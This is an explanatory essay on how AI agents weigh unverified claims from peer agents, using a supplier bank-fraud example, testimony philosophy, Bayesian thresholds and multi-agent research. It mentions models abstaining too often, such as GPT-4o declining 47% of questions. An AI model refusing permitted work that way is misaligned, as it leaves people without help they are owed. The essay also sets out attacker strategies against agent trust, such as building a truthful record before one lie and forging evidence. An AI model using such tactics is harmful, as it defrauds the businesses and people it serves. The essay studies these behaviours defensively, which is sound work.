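# When an AI Agent Should Trust, Reject or Check What It Is Told: Peer Consensus and Escalation

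## What an agent faces when it is told something unverified

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as reading email, querying databases, writing code or moving money. Many agents work alongside other agents and get much of the information they need from those agents' messages. These messages often contain unverified claims, which are statements from another agent, a tool or a document that the receiver has not confirmed. The receiver can rely on the claim, ignore it or try to find out more. Philosophers have studied the human form of this problem for centuries under the name of testimony, and accounts departments face it when they guard against fraud.

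Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers. A second agent, which handles purchasing, tells it that a supplier has changed banks, gives it the new account number, and says an invoice from that supplier is due today. The payments agent has the old account on record and no other information that would show which number is right.

An agent that takes over an accounts department's inbox has to deal with both genuine and fraudulent requests to change suppliers' bank details. Nacha (2019), the body that governs the American ACH network for bank transfers, uses the term vendor impersonation fraud for an unsolicited request, apparently from a real contractor, to update that contractor's payment details. *Business Email Compromise* (2024), a notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), reports 305,033 incidents of the wider category of such frauds between October 2013 and December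 2023, with about $55.5 billion in exposed losses. IC3 lists $3 billion in losses from these frauds for 2025 alone, second only to investment fraud.

The payments agent has five possible responses. It can believe the claim, meaning only that it uses the claim as a premise in what it does next, and pay the new account. It can dismiss the claim and pay the old account, which is also an action with risks, since that account may be closed. It can check the claim directly, for instance by having someone call the supplier on the number in the original contract. It can ask its peers, other agents that may know something about the supplier but have no power to settle the matter. Asking peers is also a check, because a check is any step that tests a claim before the agent acts on it. Or it can escalate by handing the undecided question to an authority, such as the company's financial controller. An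 authority is a person, body or system entitled to settle the dispute and bind the agents to the result. Checking and escalating take time, and the invoice is due today.

### Two errors and two fixed policies

The agent can make two kinds of error. False acceptance is acting on a false claim, which in this case sends the money to a thief. False rejection is refusing to act on a true claim. The supplier then goes unpaid, charges a late fee and may stop deliveries. False rejection is easier to overlook because, unlike fraud, it isn't reported to the FBI.

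The simplest policies are to trust every message or to distrust every message. Suppose 90 of every 100 messages are true. An agent that trusts them all will make 10 false acceptances and no false rejections, while an agent that distrusts them all will make 90 false rejections and no false acceptances. Neither agent's answer depends on the content of the message, its source or the company's records, so better evidence cannot improve either of them. How well they do depends on the mix of true and false messages they receive. If every source is reliable, as when an agent reads balances from a well-tested internal ledger, blind trust makes no mistakes and requires no checking. If nearly every message is hostile, as might be true of unsolicited bank details sent to a public address, blanket distrust is wrong only about the rare genuine message.

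The payments agent is somewhere between these extremes, and the mix of honest and dishonest requests it receives will change. Once thieves learn that an agent pays anyone who asks, they will make up a larger share of the people asking.

Applying the same moderate level of suspicion to everyone doesn't help much either. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, describes two failures: agents that rely on an unreliable source, and groups of agents that stick with an apparent consensus when one member holds the decisive fact. Raising or lowering suspicion across the board to fix one of these makes the other worse. The paper points out that human trust is conditional. A court, for example, discounts the word of a witness with a stake in the case but still protects a lone witness.

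### Sender, truth and permission

The payments agent has three separate questions to answer: whether the purchasing agent sent this message, whether the supplier has changed banks, and whether the purchasing agent is allowed to change a payee's details or order a payment. The payments agent can easily mistake an answer to one of these for an answer to another.

A digital signature or a secure channel can establish who sent a message, but not whether its contents are true. The criminals in IC3's notice often break into genuine business email accounts and use them to send requests with the wrong bank account number. The purchasing agent may also be working as intended but have copied the number from a forged letter. Conversely, a new clerk at the supplier may send the correct number from an address nobody recognises.

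This is why IC3 recommends verifying changes to account information through a secondary channel. A thief who controls a mailbox probably does not control the phone number listed in the contract. An older FBI page, also titled *Business Email Compromise*, tells staff to verify any change of account number with the person making the request, and to be especially wary if that person presses them to act quickly. Verifying does little good without a second channel, because the thief will answer any reply to the email.

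An agent can have permission to act and still be acting on false information. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, observe that older security practice often treated authorisation as a proxy for trust. Once a program had logged in and received its privileges, people expected it to behave predictably. That assumption fails for agents whose behaviour depends on the text they have just read. An agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links. Shi and colleagues therefore separate an agent's beliefs (its picture of the world), its intentions (its plans) and its permissions (what the surrounding system lets it do). They propose that the system weigh trust against risk before it executes an action, asks a human or refuses. In the supplier case, the false account number corrupts the agent's beliefs,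 but the payment passes every permission check because paying suppliers is the agent's job.

Developers of language models have worked mostly on the permission question. The purchasing agent's message combines a claim (the account has changed) with an instruction (pay today), and OpenAI warns that a model which treats an untrusted instruction as authoritative may violate its developer's or user's intent. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's published rules for its models, describes a ranking of instructions in which the model follows the higher-ranking one when two conflict. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes an early version of those rules, which ranked the platform first, then the developer, the user and the tool. That version treated instructions inside quoted text or tool outputs "as information rather than instructions to follow".

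That rule is sensible, but an agent that treats "pay today" as information rather than an instruction still has to decide whether the information is correct. Even a controller who is authorised to order any payment can mistype an account number. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that application code check every tool call against the user's authorisation and that human approval stay mandatory for payments. Human approval settles whether a payment is permitted, but it helps establish whether the information is correct only if the human knows something the agent does not, or checks.

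### Hume, Reid and epistemic vigilance

David Hume's essay *Of Miracles* (1748) makes the classic case for demanding support before believing a report. Hume held that we see no necessary connection between what people report and what is true. We believe witnesses because experience has shown that reports usually match the facts, so our confidence should vary with that experience. It should fall when witnesses contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak with hesitation or too much vehemence. It should fall further when the reported fact is unusual. Hume's example is an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince "reasoned justly", but the reports were true, so the prince made a false rejection while following a sound rule.

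Hume also thought people are worth believing because they have a tolerable memory, some inclination to truth, and shame at being caught in a falsehood. It is doubtful how much of this applies to software. Anthropic notes that agents start with no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers them. If Hume is right, our experience of human witnesses gives an agent little reason to believe another agent, so it needs a separate record of how accurate agents' reports have been.

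Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid started from trust. In a 1764 work that appears in *The Philosophy of Reid*, he argued that nature has given us two matching dispositions, one to speak the truth and one to believe what others tell us. If belief had to wait for reasons, most people could not find reasons for "the thousandth part of what is told them", and children could never learn anything. Reid also argued that if trust came from reasoning and experience, it would grow as they grow, yet it is strongest in small children and experience only restrains it. He therefore did not endorse blind trust in adults. *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity* (Diller, 2010) restates his principle as a rule to accept what others assert unless something you have learned overrides it. Reid thought that even the greatest liars speak truth a hundred times for each lie, and that nobody lies without some temptation.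 A request to redirect a payment can involve a strong temptation to lie, so Reid's reasoning supports trusting it less than it supports trusting a remark about the weather.

The two positions are now called reductionism (Hume's) and non-reductionism (Reid's), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the standing objections to each. One objection to non-reductionism is that it encourages gullibility, since it seems to permit believing an anonymous blogger whenever one has no particular reason for doubt. Reductionism is said to lead to a regress. To confirm that Alice is reliable I rely on Bill, to confirm that Bill is reliable I rely on Carly, and eventually I must return to Alice or find a fourth person. This problem is most serious for reductionists who demand proof that testimony in general is reliable. A more modest version, local reductionism,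 requires only reasons to trust this speaker on this subject on this occasion, but those reasons must not themselves rest on testimony.

The modest version seems about right for the payments agent. The usual counterexamples are young children and tourists asking for directions, who have no record of their informants. A company can keep one, including which past changes of account proved genuine. The regress is still a reason for caution about peers, because if the only support for the purchasing agent's word is another agent's word, the payments agent must then decide whether to trust that other agent.

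In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) offer an alternative to both default trust and default doubt. They argue that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, and that this vigilance is the opposite of blind trust, not of trust itself. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where we don't fear colliding with strangers because everyone is paying some attention to everyone else. This attention is mostly low and unconscious, but it rises when somebody lurches towards us. They question whether people could trust by default and turn critical only when circumstances call for it, since recognising those circumstances would already require vigilance.

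The experimental evidence that people automatically believe what they are told is weaker than it first looked. Daniel Gilbert's group showed people statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. People distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. But as Sperber and colleagues point out, learning that a Monishna is not a star makes no difference to anybody. When a later team used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

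On this account, listeners are vigilant about both the source of a claim and its content. A source must be competent and benevolent, and both can vary by topic and situation. We might trust Joan about Japanese prints, for example, but not when she is trying to sell us one. Listeners check the content against background beliefs, which takes little extra effort because understanding the message has already brought those beliefs to mind. If the two clash and the source is unreliable, the listener rejects the claim. If the source is authoritative and the old belief is weak, the listener corrects the belief. If the source is authoritative and the old belief is strong, the listener must revise either the belief or their trust in the source, and deciding which takes deliberate thought. Sperber and colleagues were describing people, who evolved among others who might deceive them, whereas software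 has only the vigilance that its makers train or build into it.

### Priors, likelihood ratios and odds

"Proportion belief to the evidence" becomes a usable instruction once it has numbers in it. The prior is the probability the agent gives the claim before any check. If 90 of every 100 messages like this one are true, the prior is 0.9. The same figure in the form of odds is 9 to 1: nine true messages for each false one. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule for combining them, a form of Bayes' theorem, is a multiplication:

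new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

To turn odds of *x* to 1 back into a probability, divide *x* by *x* + 1.

Suppose someone rings the supplier on the number in the contract. If the change is genuine, the person who answers will confirm it 90% of the time and otherwise won't have heard about it. If the change is false, the person will wrongly confirm it 1% of the time. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic works for any others. A confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.01 = 90, so it raises the odds that the change is genuine from 9:1 to 810:1, a probability of about 99.9%. A failure to confirm has a likelihood ratio of 0.10 / 0.99, or roughly 0.1, so it lowers the odds to about 0.9:1, making the change slightly more likely to be false than genuine. Whether either figure is good enough to act on depends on how much harm it would do to accept a false change or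 reject a genuine one.

Evidence that is equally likely under two explanations has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives the agent no reason to favor either, however striking it looks. The new account number does not match the one on record, but that would be true whether the supplier had moved banks or a thief had written the letter, so the agent cannot tell which happened from the mismatch alone.

The prior matters as much as the evidence. If the claim were of a kind that is true only once in a thousand times, the same confirmation would have raised its probability to about 8%. Hume's Indian prince was in a similar position. Frost did not contradict his experience, but it was so unlike what he knew that he needed very strong testimony to believe in it. Hume held that testimony establishes a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. This can naturally be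 read as saying that a claim becomes more likely true than false only when the likelihood ratio exceeds the prior odds against it.

Choosing a prior is hard because it depends on which past messages the agent counts. Perhaps 99% of all the purchasing agent's messages are true, but only 90% of its requests to change bank details are. The narrower class is usually the better guide because it reflects the temptation to lie in this kind of message, but it also has fewer past cases to estimate the prior from.

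Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds again, but its likelihood ratio has to take account of the evidence already in hand. Two independent confirmations would multiply the odds by 90 twice, giving 72,900 to 1. If both come from the same clerk reading the same forged letter, the second was bound to follow from the first, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds stay near 810 to 1.

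## When to accept, reject or check a claim

The payments agent now has a probability that the supplier has changed banks. What it should do also depends on the loss *A* from a false acceptance, the loss *R* from a false rejection and the cost *c* of a check. A 1% chance of error is tolerable when a mistake costs ten dollars, but not when it costs a company its cash reserve. *A*, *R* and *c* include staff time and delay as well as money, and all three must be in the same unit.

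Suppose for now that the check always gives the right answer and that acting correctly costs nothing. If the agent gives the claim probability *p*, its expected losses are:

- accept now: (1 − *p*)*A*, because the claim is false with probability 1 − *p*
- reject now: *pR*, because the claim is true with probability *p*
- check first: *c*, because the agent then acts correctly whatever the answer

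Accepting is better than checking when (1 − *p*)*A* < *c*, which rearranges to *p* > 1 − *c*/*A*. Rejecting is better than checking when *pR* < *c*, which rearranges to *p* < *c*/*R*. The agent should check when *p* falls between these two thresholds.

As *c* rises, the two cut-offs move closer together. They meet when *c* = *AR*/(*A* + *R*). Above that value, checking is never worthwhile, whatever the agent believes, so the agent uses a single cut-off and accepts when *p* > *A*/(*A* + *R*).

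Suppose *A* is 100 for the stolen payment, *R* is 10 for the late fee and the annoyed supplier, and *c* is 2 for the time someone spends checking. The agent should pay the new account without checking if *p* is above 0.98, refuse without checking if *p* is below 0.20, and check if *p* is in between. At the prior of 0.9 used earlier, the expected loss is 10 for paying, 9 for refusing and 2 for checking. If no check were available, the agent should pay only if *p* were above 0.909, so at 0.9 it would refuse even though nine in ten such requests are genuine. If *c* is above about 9.1, checking is not worthwhile at any value of *p*.

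The rule is an old one. C. K. Chow worked out a symmetrical version in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that may decline to classify an input. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes it for two classes, with an error costing 1 and abstention costing *c*, the system answers "yes" above 1 − *c*, "no" below *c*, and abstains in between. Yao's theory of three-way decisions allows unequal losses, and also lets the middle option cost different amounts depending on the truth. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, a study of robots that must execute, question or refuse an instruction, sets out Yao's formulas. If checking costs *c*₁ when the claim is true and *c*₀ when it is false, they become:

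accept above (*A* − *c*₀) / (*A* − *c*₀ + *c*₁)

reject below *c*₀ / (*c*₀ + *R* − *c*₁)

If the loss from checking is *c* whether or not the claim is true, this rule reduces to the simpler one. The distinction matters for an invoice due today, because delay does harm only if the supplier is really expecting payment at the new account. If the loss from checking is 4 when the change is genuine and 2 when it is not, the agent should accept the change when the probability that it is genuine is above 0.961 and reject it when that probability is below 0.25.

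### Checks that can be wrong

Few checks are always right. A fallible one costs its price plus the expected loss from the mistakes it causes. Suppose the agent will follow the answer it gets. If the check fails to confirm a true claim with probability *m* and wrongly confirms a false one with probability *f*, the full cost of checking is:

*c* + *p* × *mR* + (1 − *p*) × *fA*

Derner proves the general form of this for robots. Asking is worthwhile exactly when the loss from asking plus the expected loss from the decision that follows is less than the loss from the best immediate action.

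The phone call described earlier failed to confirm a genuine change 10% of the time and wrongly confirmed a false one 1% of the time. With these losses, *mR* and *fA* both equal 1. A call priced at 2 therefore works like a perfect check priced at 3, and the agent should make it when *p* is between 0.30 and 0.97, a narrower range than for a perfect check priced at 2. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) reaches a similar result for an agent that can hand its task to a stronger model. At its last step, the agent should hand over the task when its own chance of being right is below *q* − γ/*L*, where *q* is the stronger model's accuracy, γ its price and *L* the loss from an error.

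Peers are usually less reliable than a phone call, but the agent can ask several of them, one at a time, and stop when it has enough evidence. Abraham Wald developed the theory of this kind of sequential test during the Second World War. In his test, the investigator multiplies the likelihood ratios as the observations come in, and stops when the product crosses an upper or lower threshold.

Suppose something about the request, such as its urgency, has lowered the payments agent's prior to 0.7. Suppose also that each peer is right 80% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, and that the peers err independently. A confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and a denial has one of 1/4, so one denial cancels one confirmation and only the difference between the two counts matters. One, two and three confirmations raise *p* to 0.903, 0.974 and 0.993. Answers from peers who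 share a model or a source would move *p* less.

Asking one peer is useful here only because the agent may go on to ask another. One confirmation leaves *p* at 0.903, still below the 0.909 at which paying becomes better than refusing, so an agent that stopped after one answer would refuse whatever the peer said.

For the same reason, the lines for a perfect check are the wrong places to stop. The agent has to compare stopping now with asking once more and then continuing in the best way, and the value of continuing depends on the lines it is trying to find. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem* shows how to solve this. Write *J*(*p*) for the smallest expected loss the agent can achieve from probability *p*. Then:

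*J*(*p*) = the smallest of (1 − *p*)*A*, *pR*, and *c* + the expected value of *J* after the next answer

Because *J* appears on both sides of the equation, we calculate it iteratively. We first set the expected loss from continuing to zero and calculate *J* at many values of *p*. We then use those values to improve the estimate of the loss from continuing, and repeat until the values stop changing. The stopping lines are the probabilities at which stopping and continuing have the same expected loss.

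With questions at 0.5 each and an unlimited supply of such peers, the calculation gives this policy:

| Confirmations minus denials | Probability | Loss if the agent pays | Loss if it refuses | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.127 | 87.3 | 1.3 | refuse |
| −1 | 0.368 | 63.2 | 3.7 | ask again |
| 0 | 0.700 | 30.0 | 7.0 | ask |
| 1 | 0.903 | 9.7 | 9.0 | ask again |
| 2 | 0.974 | 2.6 | 9.7 | ask again |
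| 3 | 0.993 | 0.7 | 9.9 | pay |

An agent that used the perfect-check formulas with *c* = 0.5 would keep asking until *p* rose above 0.995 or fell below 0.05. It would ask about six questions on average instead of four, and its total expected loss would be 3.2 instead of 2.9. The gap is larger in QuantEcon's example, where either error adds a loss of 25 and each observation adds 1.25. The perfect-check formulas would put the thresholds at 0.05 and 0.95, but the correct thresholds for its noisy observations are 0.256 and 0.794. Doubling the loss from each observation makes the decision-maker stop sooner and err more often.

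Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. Their proof assumes that the observations are independent and of the same kind. The lines would also shift if the agent were about to run out of peers, since asking a question is worth less when the agent can't ask another one after it.

### What different checks cost and establish

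Even the best way of asking these peers costs more than one direct check. The four questions cost about 2.05 on average and the remaining errors add 0.87, for a total of about 2.92, while an error-free check of the right record costs 2 in total. Relying on peers alone costs less only if each question costs less than about 0.3.

The right record to check depends on the claim. Here, a mismatch with the company's own supplier file is equally likely whether the claim is true or false (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it is not evidence either way. The supplier's answer to a call on the phone number in the contract does depend on whether the claim is true. A direct check is strong evidence only if it examines something that would be different if the claim were false and that the sender could not have altered.

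Sometimes the sender can attach evidence to the message, so the receiver doesn't have to search for it. A digital signature is the most familiar example, but it identifies only the sender. Honest, deceived and malicious agents can all sign with their own keys, so once the receiver knows who the sender is, the signature has a likelihood ratio of 1 for the claim that the supplier has changed banks.

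*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. PCM, short for proof-carrying messages, is a protocol that places a separate service between an agent and its tools. This service holds all the signing keys and records each tool call in a log that the agent cannot alter. When the agent tells a peer that the tests passed, it attaches the relevant log entries and a short cryptographic proof that they belong to the log. The receiver checks these without contacting the sender and labels the claim proven, unproven or failed. A log entry that contains only the agent's own account of what happened never makes a claim proven.

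Those labels fit the three-way rule well. The receiver can rely on proven claims, reject failed ones, and treat unproven ones as ordinary testimony that may need a check. Ghosh built 926 test messages from real runs of the software, of which 712 contained lies, including fabricated approvals, altered log entries and expired permissions. A receiver that checked nothing accepted all 712, one that checked only the message signature accepted 643, and one that used the full protocol accepted 10. Verification took about a millisecond, though the sender had to wait about a second for the log to cover its latest actions.

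Ghosh designed both the protocol and the lies, so the benchmark may omit lies that a hostile outsider would think of. It still exposed real faults. In an early version, a receiver could accept a person's approval of a $5 refund as support for a $50 request, so Ghosh changed the protocol to compare the approval with the request. The 10 lies that remained all used stale evidence. In half of them, the sender cited a passing test run even though the suite had failed after a later code change. The evidence was genuine, but it showed only what had been true earlier. A receiver can reduce this risk by refusing evidence older than a set limit.

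The protocol covers four kinds of claim: that tests passed, that an agent reached a given internet host, that it wrote a given file, and that a named person approved something. None of these logs records a supplier's change of bank. The purchasing agent could prove that the financial controller approved the new account, which is useful, but the controller may have read the same forged letter.

An agent can also check a claim by recomputing part of another agent's work. Suppose the purchasing agent says that it ran the company's approved model on the supplier's letter and passes on the summary. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) describes a way to check this. A language model produces its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and given the same model, settings, hardware and preceding text,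 it will produce the same next token. A checker can therefore take the original prompt and part of the output, regenerate a short stretch and compare the two. In the paper's test, generating a full answer of 792 tokens took 32.13 seconds, while regenerating the last 50 took 2.59 seconds, about one-twelfth as long.

A short stretch may miss the part that someone altered, so several checkers each pick segments at random. If *f* of *k* segments are false and *q* checkers each test *r* of them, the chance that at least one finds a false segment is:

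1 − [C(*k* − *f*, *r*) / C(*k*, *r*)]^*q*

Here C(*k*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* segments from *k*. With 2 false segments among 20, five checkers testing one segment each find the tampering 41% of the time. Ten checkers find it 65% of the time, or 88% if each tests two. But ten checkers testing two segments each regenerate as much text as the whole answer. One checker could regenerate the whole answer with about the same total computation and be certain of catching the change. Random sampling spreads the work and lets an auditor settle for a lower chance of detection, but thorough detection still takes a lot of computation.

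The method also failed when Chong and colleagues generated text on one type of graphics processor and checked it on another, because tiny differences in arithmetic changed the output. When it works, it shows only that the named model produced the text from the given prompt. If the supplier's letter was forged and the model summarised it faithfully, every recomputation will match even though the account number belongs to a thief.

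### A two-cut-off policy in practice

Some researchers have built the choice between accepting, rejecting and checking a claim into groups of language-model agents. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes Attention-based Trust Management, a system that screens each message before it reaches its recipient. A language model reads the message, and the system records the model's attention weights, the numbers that determine how strongly it draws on each part of a text. Simple statistical classifiers then use these weights to estimate whether the message violates any of six standards: factual accuracy, logic, relevance, freedom from bias, clarity and language quality.

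For most of these standards, the system uses a single cut-off to decide whether a message goes through, but for factual accuracy it uses two. It accepts a message if the estimated probability of factual error is below the lower cut-off and rejects it if the probability is above the upper one. If the probability falls in between, the system calls an external fact checker, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model with access to web search.

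With a single cut-off of 0.56, the factual classifier caught 91% of factually false messages but also flagged 33% of harmless ones. The other five classifiers flagged at most 10% of harmless messages. He and colleagues give this weakness as a reason for the external checker, since the model may lack the relevant knowledge. They report no separate error rates for the two-cut-off version of the factual test. They report that the complete system, including the fact checker, caught between 77% and 90% of malicious messages across four kinds of attack, and flagged 7% to 10% of messages in attack-free runs that the agents had solved correctly.

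Error rates like these show why checking is a useful option between accepting and rejecting a claim. Suppose the factual classifier had the same error rates on requests to change bank details, and the prior probability that a request is genuine was 0.9. A flag would lower that probability to about 0.77, which is still far too high to refuse the request outright. The absence of a flag would raise it to about 0.985, just high enough to pay without checking. It would therefore be sensible to use the classifier to decide which requests to check by phone. It would probably do worse on bank details than on the public facts in its test data, because nothing in a model's training distinguishes a supplier's new account number from a thief's.

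He and colleagues' method for choosing cut-offs is harder to defend. They maximise the rate of correct decisions minus the rate of errors, counting a missed falsehood and a wrongly flagged truth equally. This suits cases where true and false messages are equally common and the two errors do equal harm. The payments agent receives mostly true messages and loses ten times as much from a false acceptance as from a false rejection, and both facts should change its cut-offs.

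### Unknown priors

The rule needs a probability, and the agent's estimate may be wrong. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, also considers the rule inappropriate when confidence scores are estimated from data.

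The objection is weaker when checking takes little effort, because the agent needs to know only which side of each threshold its prior is on. With *c* = 2, the agent should check at any prior between 0.20 and 0.98. An agent that estimates the chance at 0.5 when it is really 0.9 will therefore still check, and loses nothing by its mistake.

Overconfidence does the most harm near the top of the probability range. If the true probability is 0.9 and the agent believes it is 0.99, the agent pays without checking and has an expected loss of 10 instead of 2. An error of the same size near the bottom does less harm, because refusing can never lose more than 10. An agent with no idea of the prior has a good reason to check, because checking always costs 2, while paying could lose 100 and refusing could lose 10.

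Another option is to skip the probabilities and choose the pair of cut-offs that would have had the lowest total cost on past cases with known outcomes. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* reports that such methods have done better than Chow's rule on real data. However, they need enough past cases with known outcomes, and a company may have seen only a handful of fraudulent changes to bank details.

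Language models may not act on the probabilities they state. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers and found that models hardly abstained more often, even when told to use their confidence to decide. Applying the optimal cut-off to the models' stated confidence afterwards gave much better results. Models can also abstain too often. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a test in which OpenAI's older GPT-4o model declined 47% of questions when told to use a threshold of only 10%.

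It is therefore safer to have the model estimate the probability and ordinary code compare it with the cut-offs. Derner built such a gate for robot instructions. It asks a model the same question ten times, combines the votes with the model's ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk, and adjusts the resulting probabilities using 432 labelled examples. Code then picks the action with the lowest expected loss. On new household instructions, the gate's average loss was 0.28, against 0.57 to 0.83 for three simpler methods, one of which stated the losses in the prompt. The gate executed none of 142 unsafe instructions. In unfamiliar settings, its advantage was statistically clear in only about half the comparisons. Derner also chose which range of designs to consider after seeing test results, which may make the winning design look better than it is.

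Votes alone were a poor substitute for a probability. In two of the six model set-ups, gates that relied only on votes never executed a clear instruction. Even when a model gave ten identical answers, too much doubt remained about how often its answers agree but are wrong. Because the penalty for an unsafe action was high, the gates asked a question every time.

### An adversary who chooses when to lie

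A thief can change the prior, which we have so far treated as a fixed fact that the agent may or may not know. If the payments agent pays without checking whenever *p* exceeds 0.98, a patient thief will build an accurate record by sending truthful messages until the agent's estimate passes 0.98, and then send one false account number.

He and colleagues recognise this danger but do not test it. Their system records each agent's violations and, in one experiment, removed any agent whose violation rate over the latest 20 queries exceeded 80%. This rule removed every attacker and no honest agents, but the attackers misbehaved persistently. An agent that told one well-chosen lie in 20 messages would have a violation rate of 5% and would stay in the system. He and colleagues expect the screening of individual messages to catch such a lie, but screening is least likely to catch a lie that looks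 like an ordinary message.

If an agent randomly checks some claims even above the accept line, a liar can never be sure of avoiding a check. Suppose a liar gains *G* if the lie succeeds and loses *P* if it is detected, and the agent checks a fraction *x* of the claims it would otherwise accept. If checks always detect lies, lying has a negative expected payoff when *x* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *P*). A supplier with a valuable contract may stand to lose nine times what it could steal, in which case randomly checking just over 10% of its claims is enough to deter it. Someone writing from a throwaway email address has nothing to lose, so *P* is zero and the agent must check every request to remove the expected gain from lying. The same may be true of a software agent that its owner can delete and restart under another name.

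Thieves can also choose which invoice to target, so *A* should be the amount at risk in the payment at hand. An average over all payments would leave the largest ones underprotected. Thieves can attack the check as well. If a thief had a 20% chance of getting a false confirmation by phone, instead of 1%, the likelihood ratio of a confirmation would fall from 90 to 4.5. Starting from 0.9, the probability of a confirmed change being genuine would then rise to only 0.976. Paying at that point would have an expected loss of about 2.4, so another check at a price of 2 would still be worthwhile if it were reliable.

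### Actions that cannot be undone

Some false acceptances are irreversible and much worse than a lost invoice. The simplest way to allow for this is to raise *A*. If *A* is 10,000 instead of 100, the accept line for a perfect check rises from 0.98 to 0.9998. The reject line stays at 0.20, since it depends only on *c* and *R*. Derner finds the same pattern in the robot gate, where a higher penalty for unsafe actions leads the robot to ask questions instead of acting, but leaves refusals unchanged. As *A* grows without limit, the largest *c* at which a perfect check is ever worthwhile approaches *R*, because the agent can always reject the claim instead.

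Higher stakes also require stronger evidence, so a check that is good enough for a small payment may be useless for a large one. After one successful phone call, the odds that the change is genuine are 810 to 1. If *A* is 10,000, paying on those odds has an expected loss of about 12.3, while refusing has an expected loss of about 10. The agent would refuse even after the supplier confirmed, so making only one call would waste money. A second, independent confirmation would raise the odds to 72,900 to 1 and reduce the expected loss from paying to about 0.14. If the agent makes the second call only when the first succeeds, and pays only if both do, its total expected loss is about 5.4, compared with 9 for refusing at once.

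Making the action reversible can be easier than gathering more evidence. If the company's bank could hold the transfer for a few days and recover nearly all the money, *A* might fall from 100 to 5. That would lower the accept line to 0.6, so the agent could send the payment at its prior of 0.9 and someone could call the supplier during the hold.

The rule minimises the average loss over many decisions, but a low average doesn't help a company that the first bad payment would bankrupt. For such payments, a firm limit is better than a very large value of *A*, because the agent's probability estimates are unlikely to be accurate to the fourth decimal place. Under that limit, the agent should not pay on the basis of a single source, however confident it is. If it cannot find a second source today, it can leave the invoice unpaid, accept the late fee and try again tomorrow.

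## How AI agents treat what other agents tell them

The decision rule requires an agent whose confidence follows the evidence. Researchers test how closely language models meet this requirement by showing a model messages from other agents and counting how often it changes its answer. In most of these experiments, models accept false claims far too easily, but in a few they check the claim before acting on it. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether the model can check the claim at all.

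### A liar among four scouts

Anthropic reported two experiments on its own Claude models in August 2026. In one, a listening agent makes ten to fifteen scored decisions, such as which route to take, about a situation it cannot observe. All its information comes from four scripted scouts, each reporting on part of the situation, such as the speed of a particular route. One scout lies at a fixed rate, always about something that matters to the decision. The listener gets no warning that a source may be unreliable. But the scouts' reports overlap, so a false one will eventually contradict an honest one, and a listener that compares them can work out who is lying.

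Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, even those that contradict each other. "Learn who lies" ignores the liar once its reports have contradicted those of two other scouts.

As the liar lied more often, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell as low as 0.62, while that of the more capable Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. Newer models generally closed more of the gap between trusting everyone and knowing from the start who lies, and this ordering held in four scenarios.

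The task makes the listener's job easier in one respect, because there are always honest scouts to contradict the liar. But if the purchasing agent is the only source for a supplier's bank details, the payments agent has no second report to compare with the first.

### One member with the decisive fact

Anthropic's other experiment uses a design that psychologists call a hidden profile. Four agents discuss two options, such as two job candidates, and then vote. The facts that all four know favour the worse option, but individual agents also know private facts that should decide the choice in favour of the better one.

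Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model and counted how often a majority of the group chose the better option. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models between 17% and 36%. If four agents each tossed a coin, the better option would get at least three votes 31% of the time, so most models gained little or nothing from the discussion. The choice itself was easy, since a single agent that held all the facts got it right nearly every time.

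No single level of scepticism works for both tasks. In the scout task, an agent more willing to discount a lone dissenting report will drop the liar sooner. In a hidden-profile group, the same agent will drop the private fact, because it also comes from one member and conflicts with what the other three are saying.

The two cases differ in what the other three agents know. The honest scouts have looked at the same route as the liar, so their reports would be different if the liar were telling the truth. The three group members have no evidence about the private fact and would favour the same option whether it was true or false, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no reason to doubt that fact. Suppose three agents tell the payments agent to keep using the old account because they have read the same supplier file, and a fourth reports that the supplier confirmed the new account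 by phone. The fourth agent may be wrong, but the three-to-one split doesn't make that more likely.

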